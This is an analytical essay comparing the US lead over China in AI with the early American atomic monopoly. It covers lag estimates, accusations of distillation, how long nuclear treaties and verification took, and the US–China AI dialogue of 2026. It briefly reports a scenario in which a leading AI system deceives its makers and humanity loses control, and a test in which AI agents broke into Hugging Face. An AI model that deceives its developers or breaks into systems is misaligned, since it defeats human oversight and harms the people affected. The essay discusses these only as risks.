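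METR's doubling time for 2019 to 2025 is about seven months, and four months is close to the UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 estimate, which uses a stricter 80% success rate. A table in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, while Mozilla calculated 5.5 months for closed models in September. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration in METR's data at 40%, starting in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

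The same analysis finds a larger acceleration on Epoch AI's own index, where the top score has risen 90% faster since April 2024 than it did before. If the top score now gains about 15 points a year, it previously gained about 8. The table converts the two lags at each of these rates.

| Pace of the American frontier | Lag | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Task length doubles every 7 months | 14 months | 2 doublings |
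| Doubles every 5.5 months | 7 months | 1.3 doublings |
| Doubles every 5 months | 7 months | 1.4 doublings |
| Doubles every 4 months | 7 months | 1.75 doublings |
| Doubles every 89 days | 7 months | 2.4 doublings |
| 8 index points a year | 14 months | About 9 points |
| 15 index points a year | 7 months | About 9 points |

METR has given reasons to be cautious about these rates. In March 2026 it corrected an assumption in its method, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models were already at that limit. Doubling times that depend on the newest models are therefore the least certain.

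The conversion also assumes steady progress, but progress was unusually slow in the 14 months after GPT-4, so the 14-month lag amounted to less than three points instead of nine. Points from different editions of the index also need to be compared with care. In an early analysis of open-weight models, Epoch AI found a lag of three months, or about 7 points, which it compared to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. In the January 2026 scores, those two models are only 3 points apart.

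Writing about Kimi K3, thezvi made the same point without the arithmetic. He said the lag is shorter than before, "but the months are denser now," and put K3 at least four months behind and probably six. UK AISI's estimate of the lag in cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, and he thinks the shorter lag represents roughly the same amount of progress as the longer one did.

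Shulman and Armstrong had expected something much more extreme. They considered an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems and progress becomes very fast. A rival only a few months behind might then be many generations of technology behind. Bostrom works through an example in which AI takes a year to get from human level to far beyond it, and the leading project starts six months ahead of the next. Progress is slow for the first nine months and fast for the last three, when the AI does most of the work of improving itself. The leader finishes when its rival is six months in, still three months from the fast stage.

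In that case a six-month lead could be worth more than the four-year atomic one. But the example depends on a sudden acceleration late in the process, and the index shows no such acceleration so far. Epoch AI describes the frontier since September 2024 as a straight line.

At the end of 1953 the United States had almost ten times as many nuclear bombs as the Soviet Union, a lead of 3.3 doublings. That was bigger than any lead in the table above, but it did not restore the American nuclear monopoly, since the Soviet Union's 120 bombs could still destroy cities. A similar lead in AI may matter more or less than the number of doublings suggests, depending on what the country that is behind can already do.

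### Spies and queries

Espionage saved the Soviet Union perhaps one or two years. American officials now accuse Chinese AI companies of taking a similar shortcut through distillation.

American AI companies complained first. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Axios. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5 and had access to export-controlled Nvidia GB300 chips.

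The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed accusation on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also say distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

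According to the advisory, Chinese users are barred from several of the American services, so the companies go through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. The companies also share pools of premium accounts and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that by mid-2026 Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its models to reason.

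The advisory says DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But at least eight of them came out after R1, and one of those, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wasn't released until the end of September 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of V3 and R1. The list also omits o1, the model R1 is supposed to have imitated. So the advisory is better evidence that DeepSeek used distillation in 2025 than that distillation explains R1.

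Moonshot announced its K3 model 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, and K3's training data reportedly ends in early 2026. Fable's outputs could therefore have influenced only the last stage of training, after K3 had acquired most of its knowledge.

According to The Korea Times, Beijing called the accusations "unfounded", said that many AI companies use distillation and accused the United States of wanting to monopolize the industry. Several of the Chinese companies deny depending on distillation, which is narrower than denying that they use it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that the allegations were still contested. She thinks the United States, after years of controlling mainly inputs such as chips, is discovering that its models' outputs are also a form of technology transfer.

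### How many months does distillation save?

Nobody has published a direct estimate. The agencies say only that distillation makes development times "significantly shorter", and CISA's acting director warned that it threatens to close the gap.

thezvi's analysis of K3 allows a rough guess. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind the American frontier. thezvi put the whole model about six months behind and thought the later stages of training were closer to the frontier partly because of distillation. If distillation explained all of the difference, it would have saved about two months. But Moonshot also copied techniques and developed its own, which would make the saving smaller, and distilled text may have improved the pretraining too, which would make it larger.

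Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, told Axios that K3 was too good for distillation to explain. thezvi thinks distillation is clearly part of the explanation but "nothing close to the whole story."

The Decoder suggests that K3's cybersecurity results are a clue to how it was trained. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a company that distils Claude gets few examples of them. K3 was close to the leading American models on general tests but far behind in exploiting software flaws, where it averaged 32% on a benchmark against their 76%, with the American models' safeguards switched off by the institutes for the test. One would expect this pattern if K3 owed much of its general ability to Claude.

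But Z.ai's models don't fit the pattern. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by less in cybersecurity than overall, and GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at producing working attacks in Anthropic's own tests. Z.ai is one of the six companies the agencies accuse. Either it found another way to teach its models these skills, or K3's weakness has a different cause, such as Moonshot's choice of training tasks.

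### If the source dries up

Espionage gave the Soviets a one-off saving of time that Fuchs's arrest in 1950 could not undo, because they already had his description of the plutonium bomb. If the Americans had caught him in 1944, the first Soviet test would probably have come one or two years later, but losing his information would not have delayed it further.

Distillation has to continue, because each new American model can do things that the earlier outputs don't show. Cutting it off would leave existing Chinese models as they are but slow the next ones. The lag would then grow by a certain amount each month:

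lag after T months = present lag + (1 − r) × T

Here r is the speed of Chinese progress without distillation, as a fraction of American speed. If the present lag is seven months and r is 0.8, the lag reaches 9.4 months after a year and 11.8 after two. If r is 0.95, the lag is 7.6 months after a year. No one knows r, but the formula shows why cutting off distillation might have little visible effect at first and a large one later.

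A complete cut-off is also unlikely, since a company can't sell a model without letting customers see its answers. The agencies recommend checking identities more strictly and looking for accounts that are active around the clock. They also suggest giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers or secretly switching them to a weaker model. Soviet physicists had to repeat measurements because the stolen documents might contain deliberate errors, and the agencies say Chinese developers already check their data for the same reason.

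In both cases, learning from American work did not remove the need for physical resources. The Soviets knew how the American bomb worked years before they had the plutonium to build one. Moonshot still needed the chips to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, whatever it learned from Claude.

### What each side can see

American analysts had no Soviet bomb to examine before August 1949, and the date they thought most probable for the first test was 46 months too late. AI researchers can test a Chinese model within days of its release, and run it on their own computers once the developer publishes the weights. The lag for released models is therefore much better known than the Soviet lag was during the American monopoly, even though estimates range from four to eight months. Outsiders know less about the models that companies keep for internal use and the chips behind them. For example,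 they can't easily check Kratsios's claim about Moonshot's GB300s.

Hidden progress can also look greater than it is. In the late 1950s many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build more. The American intelligence estimate of 1961 put the Soviet total at four, all at a single site, while the United States had about forty. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) cites this estimate, which the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg later described, and concludes that the rush was unnecessary to deter a Soviet attack. thezvi sees the same "missile gap" thinking in claims that China has caught up in AI.

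The missile gap also shows that two countries can reach a milestone at about the same time without being equal. By Bostrom's dates, the United States and the Soviet Union put their first intercontinental missiles into service four months apart, but one of them soon had ten times as many as the other.

Secrecy can hide a lead in software even more completely, as it did in cryptography. Academic researchers discovered two of the main ideas behind modern public-key encryption in 1976 and 1978. Cryptographers working for the British government had known both since the early 1970s, as Bostrom notes, but the public learned this only decades later. Until then, anyone measuring the gap from published work would have thought the academics were first.

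## What time does either gap leave for an international agreement?

If nuclear agreements are a guide, the seven-month gap in AI is too short to negotiate a treaty with inspections, and about two months too short even to set up a hotline. The 49.5-month atomic monopoly would have been long enough to negotiate some treaties but not others.

The leader's window closes when the follower has the same capability. A government that wants to bargain from a lead has several jobs to finish before then:

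time to spare = window − time to recognise the capability − time to agree terms − time to get inspection working

The window for an agreement is the time China needs to catch up with the US. If both countries advance at the same speed, the lag between models can stand in for that time. Epoch AI estimates a lag of four months for open-weight models in early 2026 and an average of seven months for China from 2023 to 2025. China took 14 months to match GPT-4.

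Truman heard about the Trinity test the day it happened, so recognising the capability took no time in 1945. Recognition can take longer with AI. Anthropic's staff got a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch. A government that first learned of the model at launch would have had five and a half of the seven months left, and would still have had to test it.

### How long nuclear agreements took

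The table counts from the first prominent proposal for each agreement.

| Agreement | What it did | Proposal | Months to signature | Months to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Set up a body to promote civilian nuclear energy and inspect nuclear sites | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | 35 | 44 |
| 1963 test ban | Banned all nuclear tests except underground ones | Appeal by India's prime minister, Nehru, April 1954 | 112 | 114 |
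| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Barred other members from joining the five nuclear powers | Irish proposal at the UN, October 1958 | 116 | 137 |
| SALT I | Froze American and Soviet missile numbers and limited missile defences | Johnson's letter to the Soviet premier, January 1967 | 64 | 68 |
| New START | Capped deployed American and Russian warheads | Statement by Obama and Medvedev, April 2009 | 12 | 22 |

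Of the five agreements, only the IAEA's statute and New START went from proposal to entry into force within the four years that the US atomic monopoly lasted. None came into force within 14 months of being proposed, although the US and Russian presidents had signed New START by then.

The starting dates of these negotiations are debatable. The SALT talks did not open until November 1969, partly because the Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before, and the two governments signed the agreements 30 months later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took 34 months if the count starts with the first American draft, in August 1965. Even on these shorter counts, both negotiations took more than twice as long as 14 months.

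New START was quick because the two countries could build on an earlier treaty, START I, from 1991. They had been inspecting each other's missile bases for years and could reuse many of the definitions and procedures. Inspections under the new treaty began two months after it came into force. The IAEA had no such predecessor and adopted its first inspection rules only in 1961, more than seven years after Eisenhower's speech. AI negotiators would start from a position more like the IAEA's.

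Disputes over inspection can delay an agreement, as they did with the nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. The negotiators then left out underground tests, the ones that were hard to detect from outside the country, and finished the text in Moscow in less than two weeks that July. SALT I also needed no inspectors, because each country could count the other's missile silos with satellites.

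An AI agreement could save time in the same way by covering things that outsiders can check. American testers at CAISI already run Chinese open-weight models on their own servers, without entering China. Training is much harder to check from outside, because a satellite may find a large data centre but can't show what the chips inside are doing.

### Preparing to inspect AI development

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check on AI development that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The paper concluded that countries could eventually verify compliance, but that some of the technology had yet to be built or tested against determined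 cheating.

How many months it would take to set up verification depends on the method. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new hardware, so governments could probably start them first. New security features would reach data centres only as companies installed new chips, and each government would also have to be convinced that the other had not tampered with the devices.

Even a channel for reporting incidents needs preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on, and would probably need technical staff.

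The Moscow–Washington hotline is the closest precedent for such a channel. The United States proposed it in December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, and it was working by the end of August 1963, nearly nine months later. The next table subtracts that duration and three of the others from each window. For SALT I, it uses the shorter count, from the opening of talks to entry into force.

| Window in months | Hotline (about 9 months) | New START (22) | SALT I (34.5) | IAEA (44) |
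|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5 (atomic monopoly) | 41 to spare | 27 to spare | 15 to spare | 6 to spare |
| 14 | 5 to spare | 8 short | 21 short | 30 short |
| 7 | 2 short | 15 short | 28 short | 37 short |
| 4 | 5 short | 18 short | 31 short | 40 short |

A longer American lead in the past would have done little to change this conclusion. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reports that some experts put the lead at three years or more in late 2022. That would have been long enough to negotiate New START and just long enough to negotiate SALT I. But the estimate was probably too high, because China matched GPT-4 in 14 months.

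### Starting before the capability exists

Governments can make up the shortfall by starting negotiations early. For an agreement that takes as long as New START to be in force when a follower seven months behind catches up, they would have to start 15 months before the leader has the capability. In 1944, Niels Bohr proposed similarly early talks about the atomic bomb.

An agreement would be difficult to negotiate because it would have to cover models that nobody has seen. At its recent pace, the frontier gains about 18 points on Epoch AI's index in 15 months, nearly the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Officials negotiating in June 2024, when Sonnet was new, would have had to agree on rules for GPT-5.

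The seven-month lag starts over with each new American model, so an agreement on future capabilities doesn't have to be reached within a single lag. If the United States expects to stay ahead for several more years, it can spend those years negotiating over future capabilities. But seven months is too short to conclude a treaty that stops China from reaching the level of today's best American model.

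### What a pause would cost

A leader could also try to gain time by stopping. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and stops improving its models for 12 months, while China keeps its pace. China draws level after seven months and spends the other five moving ahead, so the United States ends the pause five months behind. More generally,

lead after T months = present lead − (r − s) × T

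where r is the follower's speed and s the leader's, both as fractions of the leader's normal speed. In a complete pause s is zero. The table gives the result of a 12-month pause for each lead, in months of progress at the normal American pace.

| Lead before the pause | Follower keeps its full pace | Follower slows to 80% | Follower slows to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 behind | 5.6 behind | 2 behind |
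| 7 | 5 behind | 2.6 behind | 1 ahead |
| 14 | 2 ahead | 4.4 ahead | 8 ahead |
| 49.5 | 37.5 ahead | 39.9 ahead | 43.5 ahead |

Slowing down would reduce the American lead less than stopping for the same length of time. If the American companies worked at half speed for a year and China didn't slow down, the lead would shrink from seven months to one. A four-month pause would leave a lead of three months.

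China may not be able to keep its pace, though, because some of its speed comes from distilling American models and copying methods that have worked. If the frontier stops moving, Chinese developers will have less to copy as they approach it. If China kept its full pace until it caught up and then progressed at half that pace, after a year the United States would be 2.5 months behind instead of five. If China could only imitate, it would catch up but not pull ahead.

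Nobody knows which of these cases is realistic. A complete standstill seems unlikely, because Chinese companies also develop their own techniques and distillation may have saved Kimi K3 only about two months. A company that stopped training new models but kept selling its existing ones would also still supply outputs to distil.

The formula leaves out what the leader does during the pause. American companies could keep buying chips and then train larger models when they resumed, which would regain some of the lead they had lost. They could also keep studying the models they had, which is why most supporters want a pause.

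One company can't make this decision for the whole country, either. The median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index is about seven weeks, so an American company that stopped alone would fall behind American rivals long before China caught up.

### Spending a lead

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the size of the lead will determine how safely the United States can develop superintelligence. With a lead of one or two years, rather than one or two months, he thinks the country could "cash in" part of it by spending extra time on making its systems safe. He also wants to offer China a deal, but only once it's clear that the United States will win. The current lead of four to eight months is closer to the one or two months he considers dangerous.

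The lead is even smaller in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In October 2027 the leading Chinese company is about two months behind the leading American one when evidence emerges that the American system may be deceiving its makers. A committee must decide whether to slow down. In one ending it decides not to, and humanity loses control. In the other it slows down, the government makes up for the delay by giving the leading project much of the other American companies' computing power, and the United States reaches an agreement with China in 2028.

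That ending is consistent with the pause formula only because the United States does something besides pausing. If it only paused, a two-month lead would be gone in two months. The ending also relies on advanced AI to help negotiate and enforce the agreement, so past treaties might be a poor guide to how long the next one will take. But governments would first have to trust the AI with that work, which might take them longer than agreeing on the text.

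The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt set out different plans for different lengths of lead in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

| Plan | What makes it possible | Time available for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement that mostly ends the race | About 10 years |
| B | The US government makes lead time a top priority | 1 to 3 years |
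| C | The leading company is willing to spend its own lead | 1 to 9 months, probably nearer 1 |
| D | A handful of staff inside a company that won't slow down | About none |

By this list, the United States doesn't have the lead that Plan B needs. The whole American lead over China is within the range for Plan C, and the leading company's lead over its American rivals is usually smaller. Only Plan A allows enough time for a treaty like the IAEA's statute, but that time comes from an agreement that must already be in place. Negotiators would have to get the first restrictions in place within a seven-month lead, and could then work out the rest while those restrictions were in force.

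In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate on how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Coordination among American companies would address the problem of rivals overtaking whoever slows down, but by itself it would still use up the lead over China.

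### Widening it first

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published four months earlier in May, had argued that the United States should first get further ahead. It put the American lead at several months or more and said it might be possible to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It recommended tighter controls on chips, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies.

Anthropic gave two reasons why a larger US lead would help with safety. The first is that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The second is that a large lead would make talks with China more productive by giving the United States more influence. Anthropic supports such talks in any case.

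Much of the argument depends on chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, with tighter restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

An American lead of 12 months by the start of 2028 would still require Chinese progress to slow considerably. If the lag was seven months when the paper appeared, Chinese companies would have to advance at about 74% of the American pace from then on. For a lead of 24 months, their pace would have to fall to 13% of the American one. If the deadline is the end of 2028 instead, the figures are 84% and 46%. The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible if chip controls and measures against distillation work well. The upper end would require Chinese progress to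 slow drastically or American progress to speed up a great deal.

Widening the lead also takes time that the leader could spend negotiating, and it may make the follower more distrustful, as Stimson warned in 1945. Anthropic stands to gain from measures that restrict its Chinese competitors, but its claim about bargaining has some independent support. In the discussion that VOA reported, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates talks on cooperation.

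The Trump administration has adopted part of this approach. In November it tightened the rules on renting advanced chips abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, told CNBC that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

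### No time to slow down

David Sacks, who estimated in 2025 that China was three to six months behind, argued that the United States should move quickly. He warned that too much domestic regulation could cause the United States to lose the race.

The pause formula partly supports him. A one-year unilateral pause would use up a three-month lead unless China slowed to a quarter of its normal pace. But a short delay to test a dangerous model would use up only part of the lead, and an agreed pause that both countries observed would use up none of it. A narrow gap is therefore a good argument against a long unilateral pause, but a much weaker one against short delays or negotiation.

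At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would stifle AI, but added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI is short for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.) After the summit, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

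In July, Chow described the choices facing Washington as how tightly to control access to American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to get other countries to use American AI. Chow did not include an agreement with China.

### Does an agreement need a lead?

All five nuclear agreements in the table came after the Soviet Union had its own bomb. The time before a rival catches up may therefore be the wrong thing to measure, because rivals have been able to agree afterward.

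SALT I is the usual evidence that near-equality helps countries reach an agreement. In January 1964 President Johnson proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union rejected the freeze, which would have kept it far behind. By the time the SALT talks opened in 1969, each country had roughly a thousand land-based intercontinental missiles, and a freeze no longer favoured the Americans so obviously. Zaidi and Dafoe's study of the Baruch Plan also lists equality between the two countries among the changes that might have made international control possible.

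The 1963 test ban shows that an agreement doesn't always require near-equality. The United States had about 28,000 nuclear weapons when the two countries signed it, and the Soviet Union had about 4,200. The ban didn't limit their arsenals. It reduced radioactive fallout from atmospheric tests, which was a danger to everyone. Near-equality was probably important for SALT because SALT fixed the number of weapons on each side. An agreement that doesn't limit how powerful either country can become may not need near-equality.

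AI agreements divide in much the same way. China has an obvious reason to refuse a cap that would keep it seven months behind permanently. An agreement to warn each other about an AI system that has escaped control wouldn't lock in either country's position, so both could want it whether the lag was two months or 20.

An agreement may be easier to sign when the two countries are nearly equal, but a lead makes it easier for the leader to trust one despite imperfect inspection. Suppose both countries agree to stop, but the follower secretly continues at a quarter of its normal pace. The follower would need 28 months to close a seven-month gap but only four to close a one-month gap, so the larger lead would give inspectors two more years to discover the cheating.

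### What the two governments have agreed

The American and Chinese governments agreed on little about AI before 2026. In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* says little cooperation followed until Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Bessent said at the time that the two governments would set up a "protocol", in particular to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors.

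The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in New York in September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it as part of a round of trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments formally established the dialogue, promised another session by November and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents.

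ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans call the technology super intelligence and the Chinese call it AI. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

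Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the channel would probably focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face during a test. McGuire said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

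Bessent's longer list of possible subjects included AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. On 10 November he said the next session would also cover sharing methods for testing models, as summarised in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would help prepare for inspections, because inspectors need an agreed way to measure what a model can do.

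### The Chinese position

Chinese officials present the dialogue as a meeting of equals and as part of a wider international effort to govern AI. After the September summit, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the dialogue was an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, and that it was based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. He also said the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI, Yeni Şafak reports. This follows from earlier Chinese policy, including Premier Li Qiang's proposal in July 2025 for a World AI Cooperation Organization open to countries in general.

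Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" makes a UN body with real powers unlikely while he is president, but the two governments agree that humans should keep control of AI. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). These statements commit China to talking, but not to any limit on its models.

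Bessent announced the next day that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said competition had "nothing to do with" this agreement, which fits the view that talks don't depend on a lead. But VOA found no mention of the agreement in the written statements from the meeting. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, and that they haven't decided which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough.

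By late November, the two governments had gone from deciding to talk to having a dialogue, a planned hotline and an unwritten understanding. This took about six months, which is nearly as long as the usual lag but quick by the standards of nuclear diplomacy. The United States was tightening its chip rules during the same period. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rules of 16 November, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

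The chip dispute could easily spread to the AI talks because the same two officials handle both. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested in May that separate meetings on chips might create a better atmosphere, but the governments made the AI dialogue part of the trade talks. They set the dialogue's next session for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

Three days before that session, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue should turn to what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules would be easier to check than limits on training, because testers abroad can examine a model once it is public and see whether it behaves as its developer promised. The rules would not cover models that companies keep to themselves.

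Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The trade truce between their countries runs out in January.
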